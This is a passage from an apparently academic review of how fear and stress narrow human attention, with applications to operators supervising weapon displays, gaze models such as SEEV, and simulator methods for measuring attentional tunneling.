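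Fear may also help people interrupt a habit. Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013), in *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, had 22 people press a button for every signal in a long series except one rare one. They pressed the button by mistake less often when they were expecting a shock. An operator who approves one proposed target after another has a similar habit to break when a proposal is wrong. But the volunteers knew which signal should stop them, whereas an operator may have to work out from several displays that a proposal is wrong.

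Threat does not always help people override habitual responses. *High task demand in dual-target paradigm redirects experimentally increased anxiety* (Stanković, Allenmark and Shi, 2024) cites an antisaccade experiment in which the threat of shock made people worse at looking away from a stimulus and better at looking at it. This resembles the pattern in trait anxiety, so anxiety induced by threat tends to differ from trait anxiety, but not in every case.

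Anxiety may shift attention away from goals partly because holding a goal in mind differs from reacting to a conflict once it appears. *State anxiety impairs proactive but enhances reactive control* tested the same people on both and found that the threat of shock made them worse at the first and better at the second. *Threat of shock increases excitability and connectivity of the intraparietal sulcus* (2017) reports from earlier work that threat tends to improve performance when people watch for unusual events around them but impair it when they have to keep information in memory. In *Anxiety Selectively Disrupts Visuospatial Working Memory*, Shackman, Sarinopoulos and colleagues found that memory for locations was particularly vulnerable.

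Operators supervising a weapon system have to do both kinds of task. If fear affects them as it affected these volunteers, they may react well when two sensors give plainly conflicting readings, but forget to check whether an aircraft has started to climb. They may also lose track of where a symbol was before they looked away.

### Better detection under threat

Threat can also make a faint stimulus easier to see. De Voogd, Hagenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this with 52 people in *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*. Participants knew from the colour of a central dot whether a shock was possible. A pattern then appeared for about 17 milliseconds, and a second pattern quickly covered it. Half the time the first pattern contained stripes, and participants had to say whether they had seen any.

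| Measure | Safe | Shock possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes detected | 65% | 68% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.55 | 1.66 |
| Change in heart rate (beats per minute) | −3.0 | −4.4 |
| Time to respond (ms) | 617 | 632 |

The sensitivity score, d′, measures how well people can tell whether stripes are present, after accounting for how readily they say yes. It rose a little under threat, so participants saw better and did not just report stripes more often to be safe. Their hearts also slowed more when a shock was possible, which is typical of the freezing that humans and animals show while they wait for a threat.

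De Voogd and colleagues also changed what participants expected by giving them a practice block before each main block. During practice, stripes appeared either 20% or 80% of the time. After practice blocks with few stripes, participants were less willing to report seeing any, and the researchers found no evidence that threat changed this. Similarly, an operator who has hardly ever seen a civilian on a video feed during a strike may be slow to believe that a blurred shape is a person, and fear may not correct that.

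The experiment shows that mild threat does not impair the eyesight of people who are already looking for something. Participants knew what they were looking for and that it would appear in a ring around the dot. They had nothing else to do, and four seconds passed before they could answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that frightened people notice more in general. Usually nobody is looking for a civilian at the edge of a frame, so the result may not apply there.

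### Can a demanding task protect attention?

Stanković and colleagues made 31 students anxious by showing them scenes from a thriller about a shark attack. In another session, the same students watched a documentary about the Great Wall of China. After each clip, they searched a ring of eight shapes for the two that differed from the rest and reported whether the lines inside those two pointed the same way. In half of the trials, one of the other shapes was red, which made it conspicuous although it was irrelevant to the task.

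The students' scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose by about 15 points in the thriller session and fell by about 2 in the documentary session. Their search accuracy was 88.4% after the thriller and 88.6% after the documentary, and their search speed did not differ reliably. The red shape distracted them about equally in both sessions, although attentional control theory implies that it should have distracted them more when they were anxious.

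Stanković and colleagues suggest that the search was so demanding that it left no attention for anxiety to disrupt. They did not compare it with an easier search, so this remains a guess. As they acknowledge, the anxiety may also have worn off quickly. The students did more than 400 trials after each three-minute clip and filled in the second questionnaire straight after a clip, when their anxiety was probably near its highest.

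Better evidence comes from *Describing the interplay between anxiety and cognition* (Vytal, Cornwell and colleagues), which did vary the difficulty of a memory task. Anxiety impaired performance when the task was easy, while a difficult version reduced anxiety. This is the reverse of the 2013 antisaccade result, in which trait anxiety mattered only under high load. It also conflicts with the invented example of the worried operator, whose performance failed as the task grew. One possible reason is that a hard task can push a temporary fear out of mind, whereas people who are anxious by temperament keep worrying through it.

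If Vytal's result carries over to monitoring weapon displays, a frightened supervisor with little to do may be more distractible than a busy one. But an overloaded person misses things whether or not they are afraid, so the result doesn't justify giving supervisors more work.

### Capture, disengagement and avoidance

A threatening object may attract a person's attention, which psychologists call capture, or hold it afterwards, which they call slow disengagement. People may also avoid the object. An operator whose attention is captured by an incoming missile might still look back at the video quickly, unless they are also slow to disengage.

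Many researchers have argued that anxious people are especially slow to disengage from threats. In a typical experiment, a threatening or neutral face appears on one side of the screen, followed by a target on the other side. If anxious people respond more slowly after the threatening face, the researchers infer that the face held their attention. Watson, Pearson and Le Pelley (2025), in *Isolating delayed attentional disengagement from biased orienting to signals of threat*, explain why this inference is weak. The face may have caught their attention more often, or they may have looked elsewhere before the target appeared. They may also have frozen, which would delay their response even if their attention had left the face.

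Watson and colleagues reviewed 58 data sets and could include 14 of them, with 759 participants, in a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of results). These 14 had dealt with at least the first two problems. Anxious people seemed slower to disengage from threatening images, though the results varied a lot between studies. The difference disappeared when Watson and colleagues kept only the experiments that could also rule out freezing. Slow disengagement could still be real, because the smaller set of data might have been unable to detect a modest effect. The analysis compared people with higher and lower trait anxiety and did not test what happens when someone suddenly becomes afraid.

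The experiment by de Voogd and colleagues shows why freezing matters when interpreting response times. Participants responded about 16 milliseconds more slowly under threat even though they saw the stripes better. Response times alone might have suggested that their attention was worse. Similarly, an operator who is slow to press an abort button may have noticed the civilian at once.

There is also growing evidence that people avoid threats. Robinson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people awaiting a shock turned their attention away from threatening words. They also cite studies that found a similar shift during simulated combat and among people exposed to rocket attacks. Those situations are much closer to military danger than a laboratory shock is, but the tests measured responses to words and pictures, not where people chose to look during an attack.

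People may even avoid a place where they merely expect a threat. In *Anticipatory attentional avoidance in learned threat associations*, Kiss, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) taught students that one string of letters came before unpleasant medical pictures and another came before neutral ones. The students then had to find a target in a corner of the screen. When the letters also appeared in the corners, 33 students were slower to find a target in the place where they expected an unpleasant picture. A replication with 23 students found no overall difference.

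The results were more consistent when the letters appeared in the centre. Both groups, of 51 and 22 students, found the target in the corner faster after the letters that predicted an unpleasant picture. The researchers tracked the eyes of the smaller group and found that, when the letters stayed up for half a second or more, the students looked further from the centre. The difference was only about 11 pixels, roughly 3 millimetres on the screen. Kiss and colleagues acknowledge that arousal may also have sped up the search.

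Kiss's students benefited from ignoring the pictures in the centre because everything they needed was in the corners. An operator who looked away from an incoming missile might also see more of the surrounding display, but would have to keep looking back at the missile to deal with it.

### Four events on a display

The difference between Easterbrook's theory and attentional control theory is clearest in particular cases. Suppose that a frightened operator is watching an incoming missile when one of four things happens:

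| Event | Easterbrook's theory | Attentional control theory |
|---|---|---|
| An alert flashes | The operator uses it if it seems relevant and ignores it otherwise | The operator notices it even if it is irrelevant |
| A silent civilian enters at the frame edge | The operator misses the civilian if watching for civilians seems a minor task | The operator misses the civilian because the figure is inconspicuous, unless anxiety makes the operator look around more |
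| A second threatening track appears | The operator uses it if it bears on the current task | It draws the operator's attention even if another ship is already dealing with it |
| A number changes in a table | The operator still checks it if it is known to be important | The operator may forget to check it even if it is known to be important |

The theories agree on the most common cases. Both predict that the operator can still notice a relevant alert but will miss a number that seemed unimportant all along. Their predictions conflict when something is conspicuous but unimportant, or important but inconspicuous.

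For irrelevant alerts, the antisaccade results favour attentional control theory in people with high trait anxiety. For momentary fear, the evidence leans towards Easterbrook's theory, because people waiting for a shock often ignored distractions better, though not when the task was easy. It is harder to tell which theory fits the second track, a threat that is part of the operator's job. Both theories expect the operator to look at it, and neither predicts the avoidance that Kiss and colleagues found.

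Attentional control theory is least definite about the civilian. If anxious people spread their attention, they should be more likely to notice an unexpected figure, but if they only respond more to conspicuous things, anxiety should not help them notice a small, silent one. De Voogd's participants detected faint stripes better under threat, but only while they were searching for them.

In the case of the changed number, the experiments on momentary fear give some support to attentional control theory. People waiting for a shock were worse at holding a goal in mind, and an operator has to remember to check a table that doesn't attract attention. Extra effort might make up for this difficulty, as the theory allows.

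These theories imply different advice for designers. If Easterbrook is right, the best way to keep operators checking an important number under threat is to convince them beforehand that it matters. If attentional control theory is right, they may know it matters and still not look, so the display should make changes in the number conspicuous and minimize irrelevant flashing. An experiment could compare the two theories by showing operators an important but plain number and an irrelevant flashing symbol on the same display, with and without a threat. Arousal-biased competition, in which both relevance and conspicuousness affect priority, predicts that the threat would strengthen whichever item had the advantage at the start.

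## Whether threat cuts off the edge of vision or the least important information

A civilian at the edge of a video frame can be both far from the operator's gaze and low in priority, so a frightened operator may miss the civilian for either reason. Tunnel vision, the experience of seeing only a small central part of the scene, suggests that distance from the gaze is the reason, while Easterbrook's theory suggests that low priority is.

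The spatial hypothesis holds that threat or arousal shrinks the area from which people take in cues, so they first miss cues far from where they are looking, however important those cues are. The priority hypothesis holds that threat causes priority narrowing, in which people miss the least important or least expected information, wherever it is.

In most experiments, the main task is in the middle and the less important signals are around it, so both hypotheses predict the same loss. To tell the hypotheses apart, an experimenter has to put the important task at the edge or make signals more frequent there.

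| Where the important signals appear | Spatial hypothesis | Priority hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| In the centre | People under stress miss signals at the edge | People under stress miss signals at the edge |
| At the edge | People under stress still miss signals at the edge | People under stress miss signals in the centre |

### Lights around a tracking task

*The Effect of Arousal on a Selective Attention Task* (Pearson, 1982) describes a heat experiment in which Bursill had participants keep two pointers aligned while watching for lights that flashed at various distances to the side. They missed more lights after an hour in a room at 35 to 41°C than after an hour at 16 to 21°C, and heat impaired detection of the furthest lights most. This seemed at first to support the spatial hypothesis, and Bursill called it a "funneling of the field of awareness". But participants may also have thought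 the furthest lights were the least important, and the loss disappeared when Bursill emphasised them.

In 1970 Hockey repeated the experiment with loud noise instead of heat. At 100 decibels, participants tracked better and caught more of the lights near the centre than they did at 70 decibels, but missed more of the distant ones. He saw two possible reasons. The near lights were close to the tracking task, so people may have looked at them more often. Those lights may also have seemed to flash more often, because people caught more of their flashes.

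In Hockey's next experiment, each light stayed on until the participant responded, so nobody could miss one and underestimate how often it came on. Lights came on equally often at every position in one condition, while in the other the central lights came on four times as often as the rest. Noise did not speed up responses to the central lights when the frequencies were equal. When the central lights were more frequent, noise sped up responses to lights 20° from the centre and slowed responses to those at 50° and 80°. The lights were in the same places in both conditions, so distance alone cannot explain the difference. Sleep-deprived participants did worse at tracking and at detecting the frequent central lights, but no worse at detecting the rare distant ones.

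Hockey concluded in *Individual differences in performance changes due to loud noise* that noise amplifies the priorities people already have, and that this effect is more general than a narrowing of the visual field. He also thought that introverts were already selective without noise and that mainly extroverts became more selective in noise, though he had tested few people.

Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. In 1978, Forster and Grierson used Hockey's own laboratory and equipment and found no effect of noise. Pearson describes several weaknesses in their attempt. They tested eight people but needed 32 for an 85% chance of detecting the effect. Their noise was quieter, at 92 decibels. Someone had also altered the tracking machine since Hockey used it, and participants stayed on target only 30–40% of the time, compared with 60–70% in his experiments. Participants may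 have given up on the tracking and no longer treated it as the priority. Hartley's 1981 attempt used a tracking task of about the original difficulty. Noise slowed responses to the distant lights and sped up responses to the central ones, as Hockey had found, but it made tracking worse.

### Important signals at the edge

Hockey's 1970 experiments left out the most informative condition, in which the distant lights come on most often. Forster and Grierson tested it. Their participants responded faster where they expected lights, but noise did not increase this advantage.

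Pearson also tested this with a simpler task. Students pressed a key whenever a dot appeared, either at the centre of a screen or on a circle about 1°, 7° or 13° from it. In some blocks 120 of the 144 dots appeared at the centre, and in others 120 appeared on the circle. The students knew which to expect and responded faster to dots in the expected place. They also responded faster to central dots in general. Loud noise changed neither advantage in the first experiment (17 students) or in a longer one (16 students), so Pearson found no narrowing of either kind. However, the students had only one easy task, so they never had to neglect one task to keep up with another.

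Pearson wrote that nobody had found noise to make people favour signals they expected at the edge. Spencer (1987), in *Effects of noise on visual orienting*, reports a very similar finding by Hockey in 1969, that noise improved detection of distant signals when they had high priority. Hockey supervised Spencer's thesis, so this is not an independent account. Spencer also describes a 1985 experiment by Smith in which people responded to four signals, some more frequent than others. Noise sped up responses to the frequent signals and slowed responses to the rare ones.

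Spencer's own eleven experiments suggest that such effects depend on when people learn where to look. Noise made no difference when a cue just before each target showed participants the location. When they learned the likely location only at the start of a block, they gradually stopped favouring it, but noise helped them keep favouring it. Operators are usually in the second situation, because they learn from a briefing where to expect trouble and then have to act on it for a long time without reminders. Noise would presumably make them more likely to keep watching that place even after the danger had moved.

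Cornsweet's experiment is more relevant because it used the threat of shock, whereas loud noise is not a threat. It is also a severe test of the spatial hypothesis. Participants looked at a point two feet (60 cm) in front of them and responded to lights 5° to either side of it. The warning lights were beside the head, 90° from where they were looking. In half of the trials, a warning light came on half a second before the central light on the same side. Only the participants facing shocks gained reliably from the warning. If fear cut off the edge of vision, they should have missed the lights at 90° before any others.

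Johnson and Shapiro (1989), in *Attention to auditory and peripheral visual stimuli*, also used shocks. Their participants responded to tones and to lights at the edge of vision, and on a fifth of the trials both came at once. When there were no shocks and the locations were unpredictable, neither kind of signal dominated. Occasional mild shocks made the lights dominate the tones, which suggests that under threat an audible alarm may not reach an operator who is not looking.

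Dirkin tested the effect of social threat in *Cognitive tunneling* (1983). High-school volunteers' main task was to distinguish between visual signals at the edge of their vision as quickly as possible. They did it both alone and in front of an audience that was evaluating them, which threatened their standing but not their safety. Dirkin measured their pulse to check that the audience aroused them. The results partly supported the prediction that they would do as well under stress as without it.

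These three results count against the spatial hypothesis more clearly than they support the priority hypothesis. They indicate that people under threat can still use important signals at the edge of vision, but the priority hypothesis also predicts that people will miss central signals that matter less. Cornsweet's warning lights helped with the central task rather than competing with it, and Johnson and Shapiro's lights competed only with sounds.

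### Coarse and fine detail

Threat may also affect how much detail people see. In *Freezing Promotes Perception of Coarse Visual Features* (Lojowska, Gladwin and colleagues, 2015), participants watched a dot that was red when there was a 50% chance of a shock and green when there was none. A small striped patch appeared for 40 milliseconds, 4° to the left or right of the dot, and participants reported which way it leaned. A computer adjusted the tilt until each person was right about 75% of the time, so a smaller tilt means better vision. The coarse patches had three pairs of light and dark stripes per degree and the fine ones six. On a screen 70 cm away, each stripe would be about 2 mm wide in the coarse patches and 1 mm in the fine ones.

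Under threat, the 34 participants in the main analysis saw coarse patches better and fine ones worse. For fine patches, the tilt they needed rose from 2.30° to 3.19°. For coarse patches, the paper's graph and statistics indicate an improvement, but the printed values are 1.47° for the safe condition and 1.88° for threat, which would mean that vision got worse. The two numbers are probably swapped. Participants whose hearts slowed more under threat tended to improve more on the coarse patches.

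The finding depends on how the analysis treats six people who scored high on a depression questionnaire. Lojowska and colleagues had excluded them, and the shift from fine to coarse detail was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added them back. It was significant again when the researchers adjusted for the depression scores.

Every patch was equally far from the dot and equally important, so the experiment tests neither hypothesis. It suggests that frightened people may lose fine detail even when it is important and close to where they are looking. Lojowska and colleagues think this might contribute to police officers mistaking a phone for a gun. An operator has a similar problem when a figure on the video is a few millimetres tall and might be holding a rifle or a shovel.

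### What an operator can see at the edge of a screen

On a screen 60 cm wide, seen from 70 cm away, the edge is about 23° from the centre (the angle whose tangent is 30/70). Each eye can see to about 90° on its outer side, so the whole screen is well within view for a person looking at its middle. Tunnel vision would have to narrow that range to less than about 23° to hide the edge completely.

People see fine detail only within a degree or two of where their eyes point, which is about 1.2 to 2.4 cm on this screen. As a rule of thumb, letters at the edge, 23° away, have to be roughly ten times as tall as letters in the centre to be legible. An operator who can just read 1 mm letters in the centre would therefore need letters about 1 cm tall at the edge, or larger if other symbols crowd around them. Movement and flicker are much easier to notice there than shape.

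A calm operator looking at the centre could therefore notice that something had moved into the frame without being able to tell whether it was a child, a soldier or a dog. The operator has to look directly at it to find out, and may not do so if the movement seems unimportant. People can thus miss things at the edge because they give them low priority, even if threat does not affect their field of view.

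The older experiments also covered a much wider area than a single screen. Hockey's "central" lights, at 20°, would be near the edge of this one. His 50° lights would be 83 cm from its centre, probably on someone else's console, and his 80° lights would be even further away. His results are therefore more relevant to a warship's combat information centre, with displays all around, than to the edge of one video frame. Pearson's dots, all within about 16 cm of the centre on this scale, are closer to the single-screen case, and noise had no effect in that experiment.

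### Predicting where operators look

Designers can estimate where people will look with a model called SEEV, which stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a program that simulates pilots and other operators. It scores each area of a display as follows:

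P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P is the likelihood of looking at the area. The capital letters stand for properties of the display, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the person.

- Salience (S) is how conspicuous an event is. In this program a change without any increase in brightness scores 1, and repeated flashing scores 4.
- Effort (EF) is how far the eyes have to move. The program divides the angle by 90°, so moving from the centre to the edge of the 60 cm screen scores 0.26. Effort is the only term that makes a look less likely.
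- Expectancy (EX) is how often something changes in the area.
- Value (V) is how much the area matters to the person's tasks.

The program calculates an area's value by multiplying the importance of each task by the area's relevance to that task, then adding up the results. In an invented example, defending the ship has an importance of 0.8 and checking for civilians has 0.2. A missile symbol has a relevance of 0.6 to defence and 0.1 to checking, so its value is 0.50. An IFF read-out with those relevances swapped has a value of 0.20. If the two tasks were equally important, both areas would have a value of 0.35, even though nothing on the screen had changed.

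None of the four terms represents fear, but each hypothesis can be expressed as a change in their weights. Under the spatial hypothesis, threat increases the weight on effort, so people look less at distant areas. Under the priority hypothesis, it increases the weights on expectancy and value. Under attentional control theory, threat would increase the weight on salience. Under arousal-biased competition, in which arousal strengthens whatever already has an advantage, it would increase the weights on salience, expectancy and value.

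Gore and colleagues, who include Christopher Wickens, one of SEEV's developers, report that researchers have checked the model extensively against human behaviour in several fields. But SEEV predicts where people look, and they can miss a cue for other reasons. In *Interaction of Arousal and Task Difficulty upon Perceptual Restriction*, the ice-water experiment, each display lasted a fifth of a second. Participants had almost no time to move their eyes, so looking in the wrong place can hardly explain the dots they missed.

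A simpler invented example illustrates how large the effect on looking could be. Suppose that four areas of a display attract an operator's gaze with strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and that each gets a proportional share of looking time. The most important area is at the edge and the least important is in the centre, so that the two hypotheses predict different results. Priority narrowing squares the strengths. Spatial narrowing leaves the strength of the central area unchanged, halves the strengths of the areas midway out and quarters the strength of the area at the edge.

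| Area | Position | Strength | Calm | Priority narrowing | Spatial narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target video | Edge | 8 | 53% | 75% | 33% |
| Map | Midway | 4 | 27% | 19% | 33% |
| Track table | Midway | 2 | 13% | 5% | 17% |
| Civilian alert | Centre | 1 | 7% | 1% | 17% |

With priority narrowing, the operator looks at the civilian alert for 0.7 seconds per minute, down from 4, even though the alert is in the middle of the screen. With spatial narrowing, the time rises to 10 seconds per minute. Real eye-tracking data from a display arranged like this would make it easy to tell the two apart.

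The fall from 4 seconds a minute to 0.7 matters because an alert may be urgent. If each glance lasts a third of a second, the calm operator looks at the alert about every 5 seconds and the frightened one about every 28. If the glances come at random and the operator has 10 seconds to abort, the chance of seeing the alert in time falls from about 86% to 30%. Squaring the shares to represent threat is an arbitrary choice, and no experiment has measured how much threat changes them on a weapon display.

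Raising the alert's priority beforehand makes a large difference. If its strength is 4 instead of 1, a calm operator looks at it for about 13 seconds per minute and a frightened one for nearly 10.

### Where to put a warning

The evidence favours the priority hypothesis only moderately. Hockey's results depended on how often signals appeared as well as where, and people facing shocks still used lights at the very edge of vision. The failed replications cast doubt on whether noise narrows attention at all, but they don't support the spatial hypothesis either. The threats were also mild, and most of the signals were simple lights that participants had been told to expect, unlike a civilian on a video feed.

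If the spatial hypothesis were right, even an important warning would fail unless it appeared close to where the operator was looking. If the priority hypothesis is right, a warning at the edge of vision can work, provided it is large or moving and the operator regards it as part of the job, but a small line of text in the middle can still fail.

Rarity is a harder problem for the priority hypothesis. An alert that a strike is about to hit civilians should almost never appear, so operators will have little reason to expect it and may neglect it under stress, just as Hockey's participants neglected the infrequent lights. Making the alert flash would increase its salience, which may compensate for low expectancy. *N-SEEV* (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2009) extended the model to predict how many eye movements people make before they look at a new signal, so a designer could compare versions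 of an alert before building any. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2016) recommends such models for narrowing down possible layouts.

A designer can choose a reasonable place for information on the display without settling the dispute. A large, simple mark beside the target's symbol is close to the operator's gaze, relevant to the current task and legible without fine detail. The word "ascending" next to the airliner's symbol on the Vincennes's large screen would have met the first two conditions if the captain was looking at that part of the screen and knew that an attacking aircraft would normally descend.

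## How narrowing is measured in simulators

In a simulator, researchers can run the same scenario with and without a threat and compare what operators take in. They can test whether operators respond to a signal or record where they look. They need both measures because an operator may respond to a signal without looking at it, or fail to notice one despite looking at it.

### The peripheral detection task

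In the peripheral detection task, a signal comes on at random intervals while a person does something else, and the person presses a button on noticing it. Misses and slow responses suggest that the main task leaves little attention for anything else. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out a version for driving research under the name "detection-response task". Its timing and scoring work as follows:

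- A new signal starts 3 to 5 seconds after the previous one started, at random.
- The signal stays on for up to one second and goes off as soon as the person responds.
- A press counts as a hit if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts. An earlier press is premature, and a later one does not count.
- The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of signals, leaving out signals that drew a premature press.

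Four minutes of this task gives about 60 signals. Someone who presses too early for 2 of them and hits 48 has a hit rate of 48/58, or 83%, because the 2 signals with early presses are left out of the total.

The signal can be a red light on a stalk fixed to the person's head, 20° to the side and 10° up, a light or graphic in front of the person, or a small vibrator on the body. The light on the stalk moves with the head, so people can't miss it by turning away. The vibrator places no demand on vision, but it has no position on the display, so it cannot reveal spatial narrowing.

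The standard is meant to measure the mental load of tasks such as using a phone at the wheel, and ISO warns against treating the score as a measure of crash risk. Watching a pedestrian for several seconds takes little mental effort, but the driver's eyes are off the road. An operator who stares at one doorway could likewise respond to every vibration and still miss a person elsewhere on the screen. A main task that requires one or more button presses per second can also delay responses simply because the hands are busy. A newer standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), combines the detection task with a driving-like "box task" to measure the demands on eyes and hands as well.

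### Narrowing or general slowing

To measure attentional narrowing, an experimenter has to present signals at several distances from the person's gaze. A drop in hit rate that grows with distance indicates spatial narrowing. If the drop is equal at every distance, it indicates general interference, which fear or workload may cause, so a low hit rate alone does not prove that attention has narrowed.

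Ringer, Throneburg and colleagues (2016) explain in *Impairing the useful field of view in natural scenes* why the usual detection task measures narrowing poorly. Experimenters seldom enlarge the signals far from the gaze to make up for the eye's coarser vision there. The signals also have fixed positions, so their distance from the gaze changes whenever the eyes move. Ringer's group used an eye tracker to place striped patches 3°, 6° or 9° from wherever people were looking in a photograph. They made the further patches larger and gave people enough time to see them, so that all three distances were about equally easy.

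In the first experiment, ten people also had to tell an L from a T where they were looking. Their sensitivity to the stripes (d′) fell by about 3.2 from 4.3. The loss was only about 0.5 greater at 9° than at 3°, so most of it was general interference. In the second experiment, twelve people had to keep track of spoken letters instead, and the loss did not depend on distance from the point of gaze. A crowded radio circuit might therefore make a warship's officer worse at noticing signals anywhere on a display, without narrowing the officer's attention. Neither experiment involved a threat, and 9° is only about 11 cm from the centre of the 60 cm screen in the earlier example.

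Detecting priority narrowing requires signals that differ in importance as well as distance. In this invented example, a calm operator catches 90% of every kind of signal, and stress then has one of three effects:

| Signal | General interference | Spatial narrowing | Priority narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and important | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Near and unimportant | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| Far and important | 75% | 60% | 90% |
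| Far and unimportant | 75% | 60% | 60% |

The average is 75% in all three columns, so an experimenter who reported only the overall hit rate could not tell them apart.

### Where the eyes go

The simplest gaze measure is the share of an operator's gaze directed at each area of a display. Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015), in *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, recorded it while people supervised four or eight simulated unmanned vehicles for ten minutes and searched camera images for targets. During searches, two participants directed 90% and 78% of their gaze at the image window, and 4% and 1% at the map on which hazards appeared. Between searches, they directed 51% and 44% at the map. Nobody had threatened them, so concentration on one window does not by itself indicate fear. Researchers therefore have to compare frightened and calm operators at the same stage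 of the same task.

The eye tracker failed to get complete data from two of the four participants because they squinted and leaned towards the screen to read text that was too small. If operators also lean in when frightened, researchers will lose the data they most need.

The share of time an operator spends looking at an area also doesn't show how long the gaps between looks are. Suppose two operators each spend 4 seconds per minute looking at an alert area. One glances at it for a third of a second every 5 seconds, while the other looks once for 4 seconds and then ignores it for 56. If an alert appears at a random moment and the operator has 10 seconds to abort, the first operator will always look in time. The second will look in time only if the alert appears during the 4-second look or in the 10 seconds before it, which is 23% of the time. For a weapon display, the time since the operator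 last checked an area is therefore often a more useful measure than total looking time.

Entropy summarises how widely a person spreads their looking. If p is the share of looks that go to an area, the formula is

H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

The result is in bits. It is zero if all looks go to one area, and for four areas it reaches a maximum of 2 when each gets a quarter. For the earlier example of four display areas, with and without priority narrowing, it gives:

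| Area | Calm share | Bits | Narrowed share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target video | 53% | 0.48 | 75% | 0.31 |
| Map | 27% | 0.51 | 19% | 0.45 |
| Track table | 13% | 0.39 | 5% | 0.21 |
| Civilian alert | 7% | 0.26 | 1% | 0.08 |
| Total (before rounding) | | 1.64 | | 1.04 |

Entropy falls from 1.64 to 1.04 bits. But in the same example, spatial narrowing raises it to 1.92 bits, because the operator looks less at a favourite area on the edge and so spreads their looks more evenly. Entropy also doesn't depend on which area gets which share of the looks. An operator who gave 75% of their looks to the civilian alert and 1% to the target video would also score 1.04.

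A related measure, transition entropy, is higher when the next look is harder to predict from the current one. An operator who checks the four areas in a fixed cycle has the maximum ordinary entropy of 2 bits but a transition entropy of zero.

These measures can disagree. Ayala, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty*, had 24 pilots with under 300 flying hours land a simulated light aircraft in still air and in strong wind. They counted a bout of tunneling whenever a pilot looked only outside the cockpit for at least 10 seconds. In strong wind, pilots had 1.7 bouts per landing instead of 1.1, and spent 28 seconds in them instead of 18. But both kinds of entropy were higher in strong wind, which suggests that looking became more varied. The windy landings also took longer, averaging 244 seconds instead of 176, so tunneling took up about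 11% of the time in wind and 10% without it. The increase in bouts is weak evidence of narrowing, especially since a pilot landing by sight has good reason to watch the runway.

Pupil size is a poor indicator of what a person is attending to, and it depends heavily on light. *Physiological Indicators of Workload in a Remotely Piloted Aircraft Simulation* (Hoepf, Middendorf and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in which background brightness changed pupil size more than task difficulty did. An operator's pupils may shrink just because the operator has looked from a dark infrared video to a bright map.

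### Looking without noticing

An eye tracker can show that someone looked straight at a civilian, but not that they noticed the civilian. Inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible object because attention is on something else, can happen even where the eyes are aimed. Gaze data also do not show why someone looked away. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, address this by showing people video from two robots, then replaying some of their gaze shifts and asking the reason for each. The answers depend on memory, and people may make up a plausible reason for a glance they hardly remember.

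Researchers can find out what people notice by staging a surprise and questioning them immediately afterwards. In *Will You Be Aware?*, Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with people performing chest compressions on a mannequin while a headset displayed guidance on depth and speed. After 30 to 40 seconds, the mannequin began to bleed or vomit. If participants did nothing for 5 seconds, the headset blocked their view, and they then had to say what they had seen, what it meant and what they planned to do.

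Qu's group analysed 60 trials from 30 people and judged awareness to be poor in 24 of the trials. In 19 of these, the person had not correctly perceived the event. In the other 5, the person had perceived it correctly but misunderstood it or responded unreasonably. One person saw blood, did not understand what had happened and carried on. Gaze data alone could not have separated these cases.

A similar combination would work for a weapon display. If operators never looked at the civilian and cannot describe the person, a more visible cue might have helped. If they looked but cannot describe the civilian, they either failed to notice or have forgotten. If they can describe the civilian but did not abort, they may have explained the figure away or reacted too slowly, and researchers can ask them which.

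Volunteers may also misinterpret a surprise event. In a third trial, a virtual ambulance approached with its siren on, and only one of 36 people tried to find it. Most thought the siren meant that the trial was over. Qu and colleagues excluded the ambulance from their analysis, but an experimenter who included it might have counted the other 35 people as cases of narrowing.

Stopping a simulation to ask questions also disrupts the behaviour being studied. Ayala and colleagues avoided this by having pilots rate their own awareness after landing. These ratings are a poor substitute because people cannot know what they missed. In the mannequin study, self-ratings correlated with the researchers' assessment at only 0.26.

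The main difficulty with surprise events is that people come to expect them. Volunteers in the mannequin study showed better awareness in later trials, even though they had been told from the start to watch for unusual events. Only the first event is a real surprise, so each person provides one yes-or-no result, and researchers need separate groups for the calm and threatening conditions.

Suppose 40% of calm operators and 60% of frightened ones miss a civilian. An experiment needs about 194 operators, 97 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 30% and 40%, it needs about 712 in total. Splitting Ayala's sample in two would give 12 operators per group, and the chance of detecting even the larger difference would be roughly one in six.

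The detection task needs far fewer people than a staged surprise because it yields about 15 responses a minute, and the same person can do it both when calm and when under threat. But its signals are frequent and expected, unlike the appearance of a civilian during a strike. A sensible compromise is to use the detection task throughout and stage one surprise at the end.

### Detecting tunneling automatically

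Attentional tunneling means staying on one display element or task for too long while neglecting others, whether or not the person is afraid. A system that could detect tunneling as it happened might prompt the operator to look elsewhere. Kortschot and Jamieson (2020), in *Classification of Attentional Tunneling Through Behavioral Indices*, tried to identify tunneling from people's behaviour.

Qu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from seven seconds of eye movements whether a person would show poor awareness when the mannequin bled or vomited. The network used the direction and duration of each fixation (a pause of the eyes on one spot) and whether the person was looking at the headset's graphics or the real scene. People with good awareness had made longer and faster eye movements and spent a smaller share of their looking on the graphics. The researchers left out pupil size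 because about 15% of the readings were implausibly small.

The network was right 83.0% of the time for people it had not been trained on, while always answering "good" would have been right in 60% of the trials. The data came from only 30 people, none of whom had been threatened.

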